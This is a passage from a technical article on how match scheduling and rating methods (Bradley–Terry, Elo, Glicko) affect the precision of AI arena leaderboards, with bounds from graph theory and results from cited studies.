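Osting and colleagues state the general limit behind this. If the least-sampled of n models has a total of w_min votes, then measured in votes,

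λ2 ≤ n w_min / (n − 1).

On a list of 427 models, a new model with 1,000 votes limits λ2 to about 1,002, however many votes the other models have. If the November list's votes were spread evenly, λ2 could reach about 43,400. An arena that adds models every week will nearly always have a new model with few votes, so its λ2 may reflect little besides the arena's rule for when to publish a score.

A high λ2 still limits the error of every rating gap. If λ2 is low, its eigenvector helps show where the comparisons are weak. The eigenvector assigns each model a number, and votes connect models with very different numbers most weakly. In the example with the neglected model, the numbers are 1 for each of the five leaders and −5 for the weak model, and this pattern does not harm the top of the table. For two barely joined groups, the numbers are positive throughout one group and negative throughout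 the other. This is a serious problem if both groups contain leaders.

For questions about particular models, the resistance between them is the better measure. Chen similarly argues that earlier error bounds built on λ2 alone don't capture the correct rates.

### How the error grows with the number of models

The six-model figures come from exact resistances, but theorists also want to know how each kind of graph behaves as the list grows. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied the squared error added up over all the models' ratings, for the least favourable strengths within a fixed range. For n models and N votes, they prove that no method and no choice of graph can make this total smaller than a constant times n²/N. (In their own notation, d is the number of models, n is the number of votes, and the rate is d²/n.)

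They also prove that maximum likelihood has a total error of at most a constant times

n / (λ2 N),

where λ2 now comes from the Laplacian divided by the total number of votes. The diagonal of that matrix always adds up to 2, because every vote involves two models, so λ2 can't exceed 2/(n − 1). A graph that comes within a constant factor of this ceiling has an error of order n²/N, the best possible.

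The complete graph of a round robin, the star, and constant-degree expanders all qualify. In a constant-degree expander, each model meets only a fixed number of opponents, but the match-ups are spread widely enough that no large group of models is nearly cut off from the rest. An arena therefore doesn't need most pairs of models to meet.

Shah and colleagues show that paths and barbells are strictly worse. A path is the chain from the six-model example, and a barbell is two complete groups joined by a single line. With votes spread evenly over the lines, the total error of each is between order n³/N and order n⁴/N. The resistances suggest that n³/N is right when votes are plentiful. In a chain of equal models, the average variance of a gap is 4(n − 1)(n + 1)/(3N), which makes the total squared error about 2n³/(3N). Shah and colleagues also conjecture that the sum of the inverse eigenvalues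 sets the true rate in general, which would give n³/N for the chain.

The star ranks among the best graphs by a rate that ignores constant factors. However many models are on the list, the estimated rating difference between two non-baseline models has twice as much variance with a star as with a round robin. An operator using a star would therefore need twice as many votes to match the round robin's precision, even though both schedules are optimal in theory.

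The difference in precision between good and bad match-up patterns grows with the number of models. With six models, the standard error of the rating gap between the two ends of a chain is 2.2 times that of a gap in a round robin. With 427 equally strong models, it is about 21 times as large. With the November list's 9.2 million votes, the standard error would be 2.4 points for any gap in a round robin, about 3.3 for most gaps in a star, and 49 for the gap between the ends of a chain.

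Chains improve quickly when each model also meets opponents a few places further away. Chen analyses graphs where every model meets all those within r places of it, with v votes per pair. Given enough votes, and leaving aside constants and logarithms, the error of any gap is at most of order

√( (n/r² + 1) / (r v) ).

Once r reaches about √n, which is about 21 for 427 models, the first part no longer dominates, and comparing two models from opposite ends of the list is nearly as easy as comparing neighbours. This suggests that an arena can concentrate on fairly close match-ups without turning its graph into a chain, provided that it includes match-ups between models up to a few dozen places apart.

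### Bounds for a particular pair

The total error over all models is a poor guide to whether first place is secure. In *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) replaced λ2 with the graph's resistance. They proved that once every compared pair has enough votes, the relative error of the estimated strengths scales with the square root of the resistance, and that no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors. Chen then proved bounds for individual gaps, but their conditions can be hard to check for an irregular graph.

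Han and colleagues removed most of those conditions in October 2026. Their bound applies to all pairs at once. If the models' strengths lie within a fixed range and λ2 is much larger than (ln n)², then with probability at least 1 − 1/n² the error of each estimated gap is at most a constant times

√(R_ij ln n) + (ln n)² / λ2,

where R_ij is the resistance between the two models. The first term is the chance error from the circuit, enlarged by a logarithm so that it covers every pair. The second covers what the circuit leaves out. The resistance formula treats the Bradley–Terry curve as a straight line near the true ratings, and λ2 limits the damage from its bend.

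Han and colleagues give an example in which the bend matters. One model is 120 points above a large field of equal models, and another is 120 points below it. Each meets every member of the field v times, but the two never meet each other. With 2,046 models in the field and v = 50, their large-sample formula gives a chance error of only 1.6 points for the gap between the two, because so many routes connect them. But each member of the field has only 100 votes, and the errors in their ratings all distort the gap in the same direction, stretching it by about 2.6 points in total. A confidence interval built from the resistance alone would often miss the true gap. The bias is trivial next to a true gap of 241 points, and when v is above roughly 200, it is smaller than the chance error.

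In their simulations, the same thing happened to a small set of very heavily compared competitors in an otherwise sparse graph. The estimates became more accurate, but the intervals shrank even faster and too often missed the true gaps.

The second term has the same weakness as λ2. In the evenly sampled list of 427 models, if we ignore the unknown constants, the first term is about 6 points for each pair and the second is 0.6. Adding a newcomer with 1,000 votes raises the second term to about 25 points for every pair. Nothing has changed among the leaders, so the bound, though still valid, is now far too pessimistic for them.

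Han and colleagues found a similar result on a real comparison network, men's professional tennis from 1980 to 2024, with 1,076 players and 124,005 matches. The schedule is very uneven, with players having between 21 and 1,503 matches each. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, treated the fitted strengths as the truth, and simulated the results of the same matches 1,000 times. The resistance formula gives a standard error between 26 and 78 Elo points for 90% of the rating gaps.

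If we ignore logarithms, the λ2 term predicts an error from the bend about as large as the chance error. For the nine pairs examined closely, it was only 2% to 10% as large. The 95% intervals for those pairs covered the true gap 93.6% to 96.4% of the time, even though four of the pairs had never played each other. The matches were simulated from the Bradley–Terry model, so the test supports the resistance formula on a messy graph but doesn't show that real players or AI models have a single strength.

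When a graph has no bottlenecks, the resistance itself becomes very simple. Han and colleagues prove that, in a well-connected graph where no pair meets more than once, the resistance between two competitors is close to the sum of the reciprocals of their match counts. For equal models with w_i and w_j votes, this gives a variance of about

4/w_i + 4/w_j.

The shortcut uses only the two models' own vote totals and ignores the rest of the graph. The proof covers single meetings, but the shortcut also works well for the six-model round robin, where it gives 22 points against the exact 20. For the two groups joined by 10 votes, it also gives 22 points, but the true figure is 113.

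## Which match schedule gets the most from a fixed number of votes?

The round robin was best on every criterion in the six-model example, but those models were equally strong and the operator had no earlier votes. In a working arena, models can be hundreds of points apart, and the operator has to decide where to add the next thousand votes to a graph that is already uneven.

### Adding comparisons at the weakest point

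Suppose the aim is to raise λ2 as far as possible. Let F_i be model i's entry in λ2's eigenvector, which is the pattern of rating changes that the existing votes constrain least. One more comparison between i and j adds (F_i − F_j)² to the sum of squares for this pattern, so the most useful comparison is between the two models whose entries are farthest apart.

Osting and colleagues build schedules this way. They compute the eigenvector, add one comparison between the competitors with its highest and lowest values, then recompute it because the weakest pattern may have changed. The method is "greedy", meaning it takes the largest immediate gain at each step without considering later steps.

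In the earlier example of two groups of three models with 10 joining votes, the eigenvector is proportional to 1, 1 and 0.97 in one group and −0.97, −1 and −1 in the other. The joining votes all compare the models with values 0.97 and −0.97, so the greedy method picks two models from different groups that have never been compared. Counted in votes, λ2 starts at about 6.5, and one vote between these two models raises it by about 0.7. One more vote inside a group would raise it by less than 0.001.

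Finding the best possible schedule is NP-hard when comparison counts must be whole numbers, so large cases need a shortcut like the greedy method. It misses the best graph in some small cases, but with 50 and 100 competitors its graphs came close to the theoretical upper bound for λ2 and clearly beat typical random graphs.

The method uses only the record of which models have been compared with each other. An arena would also need to account for how evenly matched the models are, because the gain from one vote is p(1 − p)(F_i − F_j)², where p is the probability that model i wins. Without the p(1 − p) factor, the method might keep pairing the best model with the worst, even though the result is predictable.

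### Films and football

Osting and colleagues tried the method on Yahoo's film ratings. They kept 2,367 films with at least ten ratings each and counted a comparison whenever one user had rated two of the films. This gave 8.3 million comparisons covering 67% of all pairs, yet λ2 was only 154, compared with an upper limit of about 7,036. Adding 832 chosen comparisons, 0.01% of the total, raised λ2 to 333, while adding 832 random ones left it at 154.

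The size of the steps suggests that this large gain came from strengthening the links to single films or tiny groups of films that few users had rated. If a graph of n films has a weak split with k films on one side, one more comparison across the split raises the cap that the split places on λ2 by n/(k(n − k)). If the split divided this list in half, 832 comparisons would raise the cap by only about 1.4. The largest observed rise from a single comparison was about 1, which is what the formula gives when k = 1. Random additions gave each film an average of 0.7 extra comparisons, too few to help the weakly connected films.

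The well-known films already had thousands of comparisons each, so we can infer little about their order from the doubling of λ2. Similarly, in the earlier case of the neglected weak model, λ2 was low but the leaders' ratings were precise.

College football has larger weak spots. In the 2011–12 season, the 246 teams of the top American division played 1,430 games, mostly within their own conferences. One conference, the SWAC, played so few outside games that it alone kept λ2 from exceeding 1.04. Osting and colleagues compared the real schedule with random and greedily designed schedules of about the same size. In the table, average precision is close to the harmonic mean of the eigenvalues, so higher is better. The last column converts this precision into the typical error of a rating gap.

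| Schedule | λ2 | Average precision | Typical error (real schedule = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.70 | 8.78 | 100 |
| Random | 2.89 | 9.68 | 95 |
| Designed | 6.63 | 10.71 | 91 |

The designed schedule has more than nine times the λ2 of the real one, but its typical error is only 9% smaller. The league could match that average precision by playing 22% more games in its existing pattern. By the D-criterion, the random schedule was slightly worse than the real one (2.358 against 2.363). The large gain is in comparisons between a nearly isolated conference and everyone else. These matter a great deal for a national ranking, so Osting and colleagues recommend more games between conferences.

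A simulation also tested whether a better-connected schedule leads to better ratings. It used the 119 teams of the upper subdivision and their 693 games, with invented true ratings and simulated results. The total error (the square root of the summed squared errors) was 17.3, and 35% of pairs came out in the wrong order. Doubling the number of games with ones chosen to improve connectivity reduced the error to 11.4 and the share of misordered pairs to 27%. Doubling it with random games reduced them to 13.3 and 30%.

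Playing the original fixtures twice should cut the error by a factor of √2, to about 12.2. The chosen games did a little better than that and the random ones a little worse, so most of the improvement came from having more games. The data were also very noisy, with a starting error of about 1.6 per team, larger than the standard deviation of 1 among the true ratings. The test supports careful scheduling, but the benefit is much closer to the modest difference in average precision than to the huge difference in λ2.

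An operator who cares about the average gap can keep the step-by-step method and replace the quantity it maximizes. Wang and colleagues derive how quickly the total variance falls as a pair gains information. In terms of the electrical circuit, send one unit of current in at model i and out at j, and measure each model's voltage relative to the average. One more vote between i and j lowers the total variance of the ratings by approximately

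p(1 − p) × the sum of the squared voltages.

This sum is large when the two models belong to big groups with few links between them, and smaller when one of the two is the only badly measured model.

### A test with human judges

Shah and colleagues used paid workers on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk to test the effect of graph shape. The workers compared the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs, and the distances between pairs of American cities. All three have correct answers, so the researchers could measure the error of the fitted scores directly. An arena can't do this, because nobody knows the true strength of a chatbot.

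Each task had 140 workers, who were paid 20 cents each and randomly assigned to one of five comparison graphs: a complete graph, an expander, a two-dimensional grid, a barbell or a path. Each fit used the answers of five workers drawn at random from those assigned the same graph. The fits used the Thurstone model, which is similar to Bradley–Terry but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

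The complete graph generally had the lowest error and the path the highest, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that the shape of the graph matters with human judges, whose answers don't follow any rating model exactly. But the comparisons were easier than those between chatbots at the top of an AI leaderboard, where votes split almost evenly. In separate runs of the same tasks, workers gave the wrong answer in 6% of direct comparisons of circles, 13% of ages and 17% of distances.

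The complete graph also needs at least one comparison for every pair, so Shah and colleagues recommend an expander with few opponents per model when data are scarce. If each of 427 models had 20 opponents, the graph would have 4,270 pairs instead of 90,951.

### Even matches and long chains

A vote gives the most information when the two models are evenly matched, but pairing only models that are next to each other in the ranking turns the comparison graph into a chain. This conflict doesn't appear in football margins.

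Suppose two models are 400 points apart and an operator has N votes to measure the gap. If all the votes compare the two models directly, each carries 0.083 units of information, and the variance of the estimate is 12.1/N. The operator could instead link them through three models spaced 100 points apart, with N/4 votes for each of the four steps. Each vote would then carry 0.230 units, nearly three times as much, but each step would get only a quarter of the votes and the four variances would add up to 69.4/N. Direct comparison therefore needs less than a fifth as many votes for the same precision.

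| Route | Votes for a 400-point gap | Votes for a 1,000-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 900 | 24,000 |
| Two equal steps | 1,700 | 6,000 |
| Four equal steps | 5,200 | 7,800 |
| Ten equal steps | 30,600 | 32,700 |

The table shows roughly how many votes each route needs for a standard error of 20 points. With k equal steps across a gap of g natural-log units, the variance is

4k² cosh²(g/2k) / N.

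For measuring a large rating gap between two models, lopsided matches are far better than a chain of nearly even ones. Comparing the two models through a third model halfway between them beats matching them directly only when the gap exceeds about 578 points. If the operator can freely choose the gap between matched models, the best choice is about 417 points, where the stronger model wins 92% of the votes.

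Using such long steps everywhere has two drawbacks. First, it skips the models in between, which a leaderboard has to rank anyway and which the votes in a chain also measure. Second, gaps estimated from lopsided results depend more on the rating model being right. If careless voting lowers the stronger model's win rate from 91% to 88%, the fitted gap shrinks from 400 points to 346. In an even match, a change of three percentage points moves the gap by only 21 points.

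The best schedule for a whole leaderboard depends on which rating gaps matter. Suppose six models are spaced 100 Elo points apart, and the operator divides 1,500 votes equally among the pairs each schedule permits. The table gives the standard errors in Elo points, and its last column gives the square root of the average variance over all 15 pairs.

| Permitted pairs | Top two models | Top and bottom models | All pairs |
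|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours only | 21 | 47 | 32 |
| Neighbours, plus top against bottom | 22 | 35 | 29 |
| Models up to two places apart | 23 | 35 | 26 |
| Every pair | 25 | 29 | 25 |

Matching only models adjacent in rank gives the most precise estimate of the gap between the top two, but the worst precision overall. Adding a single long-range pair increases the error in the top-two gap by less than a point and cuts the error in the gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked models by a quarter. Also matching models two places apart gives almost the same average precision as a round robin. An operator can thus favour close matches without losing much precision, as long as the schedule includes some pairs further apart in rank.

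### Pair selection in AI arenas

LMSYS said in its 2024 account of Chatbot Arena that it already concentrated votes on models of similar performance, and it proposed a more systematic rule. The rule draws each pair with a probability proportional to the amount by which one more vote would shrink the confidence interval for that pair's win rate. If a pair has n votes and a spread of s, the shrinkage is

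s/√n − s/√(n + 1), or about s/(2n^1.5).

With equal spreads, a pair with 100 votes is therefore eight times as likely to come up as a pair with 400.

LMSYS tested the rule on votes simulated from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to 213,576 real ones. Estimating pairwise win rates to a precision of 0.2 took 4,400 votes with the rule and 6,800 with random selection, or 54% more. Estimating the scores to a precision of 0.3 natural-log units (about 52 Elo points) took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random selection, or only 5% more.

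A pair's win rate can be learned only from that pair's own battles, so adding votes to neglected pairs helps a lot. A model's score also draws on indirect evidence, so in a well-connected graph it hardly matters whether a particular pair has 100 votes or 400. The rule also handles each pair in isolation, so it would treat two neglected pairs alike even if one were the only link between two halves of the list.

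Inclusion Arena, the live leaderboard run by Wang and colleagues, selects opponents by rating. A new model first goes through placement matches, which work like a binary search. It plays a set number of battles against the model in the middle of the list, then moves to the upper or lower half depending on the result and repeats the process there. The search ends when the new model wins about half of its battles against an opponent or when fewer than three candidates remain. At ten battles per round, the number Wang and colleagues used in one test, placing a model in a list of 427 would take about eight rounds and 80 votes.

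This gives only a rough starting point. A newcomer 100 points better than the middle model has an 11% chance of losing most of its ten battles and going to the wrong half. Its starting rating comes only from the last round, where ten votes give a standard error of about 110 points. Later battles can correct a bad start, because a misplaced model will win or lose far more often than expected.

After placement, Inclusion Arena uses proximity sampling, which mostly restricts battles to models within a fixed number of rating points of each other. Within that range, it favours pairs that have met less often. If a model has too few rivals in range, the algorithm adds the nearest ones outside it.

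Wang and colleagues simulated 100 models with ratings spread over 1,000 points and varied the maximum rating gap between opponents. The ratings were most accurate when the maximum was about 150 points. In a related calculation, proximity sampling had 37% less total variance than random pairing with 10,000 battles, and 32% less with a million. Random pairing would need about 59% and 46% more votes, respectively, to match these results.

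As the limit on the rating gap between paired models grows, the error first falls and then rises. It falls because each increase adds longer links to the graph, and it rises once the added pairs are so lopsided that they waste votes. If ratings are spread evenly over 1,000 points, a vote between two random models carries about 0.13 units of information on average, compared with about 0.24 for a vote between models within 150 points of each other.

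A 150-point limit also leaves the graph far from a chain. With 100 models spread over 1,000 points, each model can meet roughly 15 others on either side. Once that number reaches √100, or 10, the length of the list no longer dominates Chen's bound for nearest-neighbour graphs. The simulation of rating accuracy also included some battles outside the limit, which helped keep the graph connected.

The gain depends on the models being widely spread, so it nearly vanishes among the top ten on Arena's November list.

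Wang and colleagues got a less favourable result for proximity sampling when they replayed 1,093,875 Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models. They used the first 20% of the votes for initial ratings, then added the rest in date order, keeping only battles between models whose ratings differed by no more than a set limit. Narrow limits did worse than Chatbot Arena's original mix of battles, and proximity sampling matched that mix only at a limit of about 250 points, when it was using more than 56% of the votes. With a wider limit, it came within 3.07 points of the reference ratings using 66% of the votes, while the original mix needed 75% to come within 3.00.

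That is a saving of about an eighth, much less than in the simulation. The replay could use only recorded battles, and many models had few against close rivals. The reference ratings also came from the same full set of votes, so the test measures how quickly a subset reproduces the final leaderboard, not how accurate either is.

Ratings from Inclusion Arena's own data, collected with proximity sampling, varied less between bootstrap samples than ratings from a simulated dataset of the same size with random pairs. Of the 15 models that had fewer battles under proximity sampling than under random pairing, 11 still had steadier ratings. But a few recently added models with little data had less steady ratings. Wang and colleagues also kept only pairs with more than 2,000 comparisons, which removed the least-compared pairs from the graph.

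These tests suggest that a schedule should favour close opponents without setting a strict limit on the rating gap. The best limit was about 150 points on an evenly filled list of 100 simulated models, but on real votes a limit below 250 did harm. An operator can't know the right limit in advance for a list that keeps changing, and the six-model example shows that a modest share of matches between models with more distant ratings protects the ranking with little loss of efficiency.

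### Votes for a narrower question

Most leaderboard readers don't need to know the rating gap between every pair of models. To find out which of two leading models is better, an operator gets the most from a fixed number of votes by matching the two directly. With N direct votes between two equally strong models, the variance of the estimated gap is 4/N. If the operator instead gives each model N/2 votes against other, precisely rated models of the same strength, each rating has a variance of 8/N and the gap has a variance of 16/N, so indirect matches need four times as many votes for the same precision.

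Suppose the two leaders already have 20,000 votes each in a well-connected graph, which gives their gap a standard error of about 3.5 points. Another 5,000 votes would reduce it to 3.3 if they were spread over other opponents, or to 2.8 if they were all between the two leaders.

Direct votes have a further advantage when the models are related. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) simulates a lab deciding whether a new version of a model beats the old one. The simulation uses a rating model, fitted to 2024 arena votes, in which the odds between related models are more extreme than their scores imply. With 3,000 votes against unrelated opponents, the plain Bradley–Terry estimate of the win rate is typically off by 2.7 percentage points, and nearly all of that error is bias that more votes wouldn't remove. The error falls to 0.9 points if the 3,000 votes instead compare the two versions directly.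 Yet redistributing votes across the whole leaderboard to take advantage of these relationships would reduce the number of votes needed by only about 2.5%.

Finding the best k models lies between these two tasks. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, treat it as a game. A designer divides the comparisons among all pairs of models, and an adversary then picks the hardest pair to separate that has one model in the top k and one outside it. For the top ten of 427 models, the adversary has 4,170 such pairs to choose from. The best schedule is the designer's strategy at the game's equilibrium. It depends on the models' unknown strengths, so their procedure estimates it as results come in. They prove that this procedure needs the fewest comparisons possible in the limit as the allowed probability of error approaches zero.

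*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) covers arenas that score several skills, such as code and mathematics. Its method looks for the models that no single rival beats on every skill, and it stops scheduling matches for a model once the evidence settles whether it is one of them. Each undecided model meets opponents drawn at random from all the models, including those already settled. This concentrates votes on the models that are hard to classify, while the random opponents keep the comparison graph from shrinking to a small cluster.

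The tests drew votes from three public sets of arena battles, with between 8 and 35 models each. A conventional Bradley–Terry fit with evenly spread votes needed between 1.2 and 18 times as many comparisons as the method did, and the least efficient alternative needed up to 301 times as many. No method made a mistake in any of the 100 trials per dataset, although the rules allowed a 5% error rate, so all of them probably collected more votes than necessary. Stopping early saves many votes only when many of the models are easy to classify. In a simulation where all the losing models were equally hard to classify, it saved almost nothing.

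*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that to get valid intervals from a schedule that reacts to earlier votes, an operator must know the probability with which it chose each pair and weight the vote by its inverse. Otherwise, frequently chosen pairs have too much influence whenever the Bradley–Terry model is only approximately right.

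The weighting can cancel much of the gain from a clever schedule. Suppose 90% of the votes go to a favoured tenth of the pairs. Each vote on a neglected pair must then count 81 times as much as a vote on a favoured one. As a result, 10,000 of these votes estimate an average over all pairs only about as precisely as 1,200 evenly spread votes would.

Sargent and colleagues reduce this cost with votes from AI judges. A judge predicts the human preference on a large set of extra prompts, and the human votes correct its bias. The method gives the judge less weight on pairs where it predicts badly, so in large samples the judge never makes the estimates less precise. In simulations, the method let the operator shift votes toward cheaper comparisons and cut costs by up to 53% at the same precision. Sargent and colleagues also prove that, with an imperfect judge, the operator must keep choosing some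 pairs at random no matter how many votes it has collected.

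## Does it matter whether ratings are updated match by match or fitted all at once?

The ratings discussed so far all come from fitting every vote at once. Chatbot Arena began with Elo, which adjusts two models' ratings after each vote and does not use that vote again. Both methods use the same formula for the chance of winning and, when applied carefully, produce nearly the same leaderboard. But updating match by match adds errors, and a bottleneck in the comparison graph makes them worse.

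### One vote, one small step

After each vote, Elo changes both models' ratings by the rule

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie. The expected result is the win probability implied by the two ratings before the vote, and K sets how far one vote can move them. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reproduces Chatbot Arena's early code, which used K = 4.

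Suppose A has 1,100 points and B has 1,000, so A's expected result is 0.64. If A wins, it gains 4 × 0.36 = 1.44 points and B loses the same amount. If B wins, A loses 2.56 points and B gains them. If A wins 64% of the time, these gains and losses cancel on average and the ratings stay near their current values.

The Elo update rule follows from the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The slopes found earlier for a single vote, 1 − p after a win and −p after a loss, both equal the result minus the expected result. Each Elo update therefore moves the two ratings in the direction that increases the log-likelihood of that vote, with a step size of η = K/173.7 in natural-log units, or 0.023 for K = 4. A Bradley–Terry program instead finds the ratings that maximize the likelihood of all the votes together.

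### How a result spreads

When A beats B, Elo changes only those two ratings. If C beat A last week, a full refit would now give C some credit for beating a stronger opponent. Under Elo, C's rating stays the same until C plays again.

The choice of method matters most when few votes connect groups of models. In the earlier example, six equal models formed two groups of three, with only 10 of 1,500 votes joining the groups. Suppose instead that one group is much stronger, and every model starts at 1,000 points. Under Elo, battles within a group don't change its average rating, so only the 10 joining votes can change the gap between the groups' averages. If the stronger group wins eight of them and results within each group are even, Elo with K = 4 transfers about 12 points in total, leaving the averages about 8 points apart. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same votes puts the groups 241 points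 apart. That estimate is very imprecise, but unlike Elo's, it doesn't depend on the models starting with equal ratings.

Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, worked out how fast Elo converges on a general graph. A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present one, and Elo qualifies if each match draws its pair at random with fixed probabilities. Let λ be the algebraic connectivity of the graph weighted by those probabilities, which is the same scaling as in Shah and colleagues' bound. Now imagine two copies of the league that start with different ratings but have the same matches and results. The expected squared distance between their ratings shrinks with every match by at least a fraction

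κ = (1/8) e^(−2M) η λ,

where M is the largest strength allowed, in natural-log units. Halving λ therefore doubles the number of matches this bound requires before the starting ratings stop mattering.

The ratings never settle completely, because each vote moves them again. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti therefore average them over t matches after an initial period. Leaving out constants and the dependence on M, they prove that the average squared error per model is at most of order

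(1/(λn)) × (η + (ln n)²/(λt)).

In a round robin, λn is about 2, so the factor in front has little effect. With two complete groups joined by k pairs, and every permitted pair equally likely to play, λn is at most of order k/n², and the guarantee requires roughly n³/k matches. Choosing the best probabilities for the same pairs cuts this to about n matches, ignoring logarithmic factors. In simulations with two groups of 20 players joined by a single pair, ratings converged much faster under the optimized schedule than under the uniform one. But the few players who link the groups may have to play a very large number of matches.

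With a suitable step size, the bound on Elo's total error matches Shah and colleagues' bound for the full fit on well-connected graphs, up to logarithmic factors. On a graph with a bottleneck, the Elo bound is weaker by a factor of about 1/(λn). Both are upper bounds, so they don't prove that Elo always does worse on such graphs. The analysis caps every rating at M, which real Elo systems rarely do. In the simulations, though, ratings stayed bounded without a cap when the steps were small.

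### The order of the votes and the size of K

Suppose models A and B start with equal ratings and play each other 100 times, winning 50 each. Bradley–Terry rates them equal regardless of the order of the wins. But if A wins the first 50 matches and B wins the last 50, Elo with K = 4 puts A 154 points ahead at halfway and B 66 points ahead at the end. Real votes arrive more evenly mixed, but Elo still gives more weight to the most recent ones.

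A fixed K therefore leaves permanent noise in the table. Each vote pulls a rating gap toward its true value by an amount proportional to η, and adds random error with a variance proportional to η². If the Bradley–Terry model is right and the steps are small, the two balance when the variance of the gap is about η. In Elo points, the typical error is

√(173.7 × K),

or 26 points for K = 4 and 75 for K = 32. Neither more votes nor a better graph reduces it. The top ten models on Arena's November list span only 26 points, so a single run of Elo with K = 4 would keep reshuffling them.

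A smaller K reduces the noise in ratings, but a new model's rating then takes longer to approach its true value. Against evenly matched, accurately rated opponents, a new model covers about 63% of the distance to its true rating in 695/K battles, or 174 battles when K = 4. Reducing the noise to 3 points would require a K of about 0.05, and the new model would then need more than 13,000 battles to cover the same 63%.

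LMSYS couldn't find a K that kept ratings stable but let new models' ratings adjust quickly enough, so it ran Elo over 1,000 random orderings of the votes and combined the results. The average ratings were very close to the Bradley–Terry ones, and the rankings were almost identical. But the confidence intervals were too wide because they reflected the noise in a single run of Elo rather than in the average. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) also found that language models' Elo ratings were highly sensitive to the order of comparisons and Elo's settings, especially when the models were similarly good.

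Another fix is to shrink K, Elo's step size, as votes accumulate. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) show in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that if the step size shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of matches, Elo's average prediction error approaches that of the best fixed set of ratings. In the long run, the ratings converge to the full Bradley–Terry fit.

A fixed K makes more sense for chess players, whose strength changes. Zanetti (2026), in *Matrix concentration inequalities for time-inhomogeneous Markov chains*, extends the earlier analysis to this case. If Δ measures how much the true strengths drift per match, the long-run squared error is at most

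(Δ + 2η²)/κ.

Since κ is proportional to ηλ, this bound is proportional to (Δ/η + 2η)/λ. Ratings lag behind the drift Δ when the step size η is too small, and become noisy when it is too large. A low λ makes both errors worse. The bound is smallest when η is proportional to √Δ. An AI model with fixed weights has zero drift, so smaller steps are better, given enough votes.

Companies can change a hosted model without notice, so LMSYS listed dated versions separately. In December 2023, the March version of GPT-4 scored 1,201 and the June version scored 1,152. When the operator knows the date of a change, separate entries seem better than raising Elo's K, which would also make every other rating noisier.

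### Glicko

Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, called it Elo's fundamental weakness that it treats all ratings as equally precise. His Glicko system, introduced in 1995, gives each player a second number, the rating deviation or RD, which works like a standard error. With q = 1/173.7, the update after a batch of matches is

1/(new RD)² = 1/(old RD)² + q² × sum of g² p(1 − p),

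new rating = old rating + q × (new RD)² × sum of g (result − expected result).

The factor g gives less weight to matches against opponents whose ratings are uncertain. It is nearly 1 for a well-measured opponent and 0.67 for one with a rating deviation of 350, the usual starting value.

Suppose a newcomer with an RD of 350 beats a well-measured opponent that has the same rating. The newcomer gains 175 points and its RD falls to 247. An established player with an RD of 30 would gain 2.6 points from the same win. In effect, Glicko is Elo with a separate K for each player, here 350 for the newcomer and about 5 for the established player.

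A Glicko update is closely related to a full fit. *Rating formulae for ICCF system* describes a Glicko-type system for correspondence chess in which each update takes one step toward the most probable rating, given the results and a bell-shaped prior whose width is the player's rating deviation (RD). After 100 battles against equally strong opponents with well-measured ratings, a newcomer's RD is 34.6 points, while the Bradley–Terry standard error would be 34.7. *glicko boost* explains that the original Glicko system also increases each RD over time, to √(RD² + c²) with a maximum of 350. An AI arena whose models don't change could set c to zero.

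However, Glicko's uncertainty reflects how much each model has played, not how the errors of different models are related, so it can miss a bottleneck completely. In the two-group schedule with 10 joining votes, every model has about 500 votes and so an RD of about 16. Combining two of these RDs gives a standard error of 22 points for the gap between models in different groups, but the true figure is 113.

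### A comparison on arena votes

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, compared Elo, Glicko, Bradley–Terry and a Markov-chain method in which imaginary walkers move between models and tend to stay with winners. They used 244,978 Chatbot Arena battles among 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 per model. A second dataset, SLAM, had 2,858 battles among 11 models, with 501 to 529 per model.

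Their transitivity score is the share of model triples that the ranking puts in the expected order, counting only triples in which the first model won most of its battles against the second, and the second won most of its battles against the third. To test prediction, they fitted each system to 75% of the votes and used it to forecast wins in the rest. They scored the forecasts with F1, which is 1 when forecast and actual wins match perfectly.

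| System | Transitivity, Arena | Transitivity, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 68% | 53% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Bradley–Terry | 77% | 57% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 52% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

They also tried 100 settings for each rating system with adjustable parameters. Elo's F1 score varied most and Glicko's varied least. On the SLAM votes, Daynauth and colleagues found that some models' Elo ranks depended on K and on the number of shuffled match orders, even with 1,000 orders. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets.

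Michigan Engineering's summary, *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), reports that Glicko tends to give the most consistent results, especially with uneven numbers of comparisons, and that Bradley–Terry could be accurate "only when each model had an even number of comparisons." The table doesn't support so strong a claim, because Bradley–Terry had the best transitivity score of the four methods on the uneven Arena data, 20 percentage points above Glicko. Glicko's consistency here means that its results hold up when its settings change, and basic Bradley–Terry has no settings to change.

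Statistical theory also contradicts the summary. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the wins predicted from the true strengths are right on average for every pair, whether the pair has been compared 10 times or 10,000. Uneven counts therefore make some ratings less precise but don't push them up or down in large samples. In a well-connected graph of similar models, the standard error would be about 11 points for a model with 954 battles and 2 points for one with 30,416. Small samples do exaggerate lopsided results slightly, by about 0.3 points for a model that wins 76% of 954 battles against well-measured opponents.

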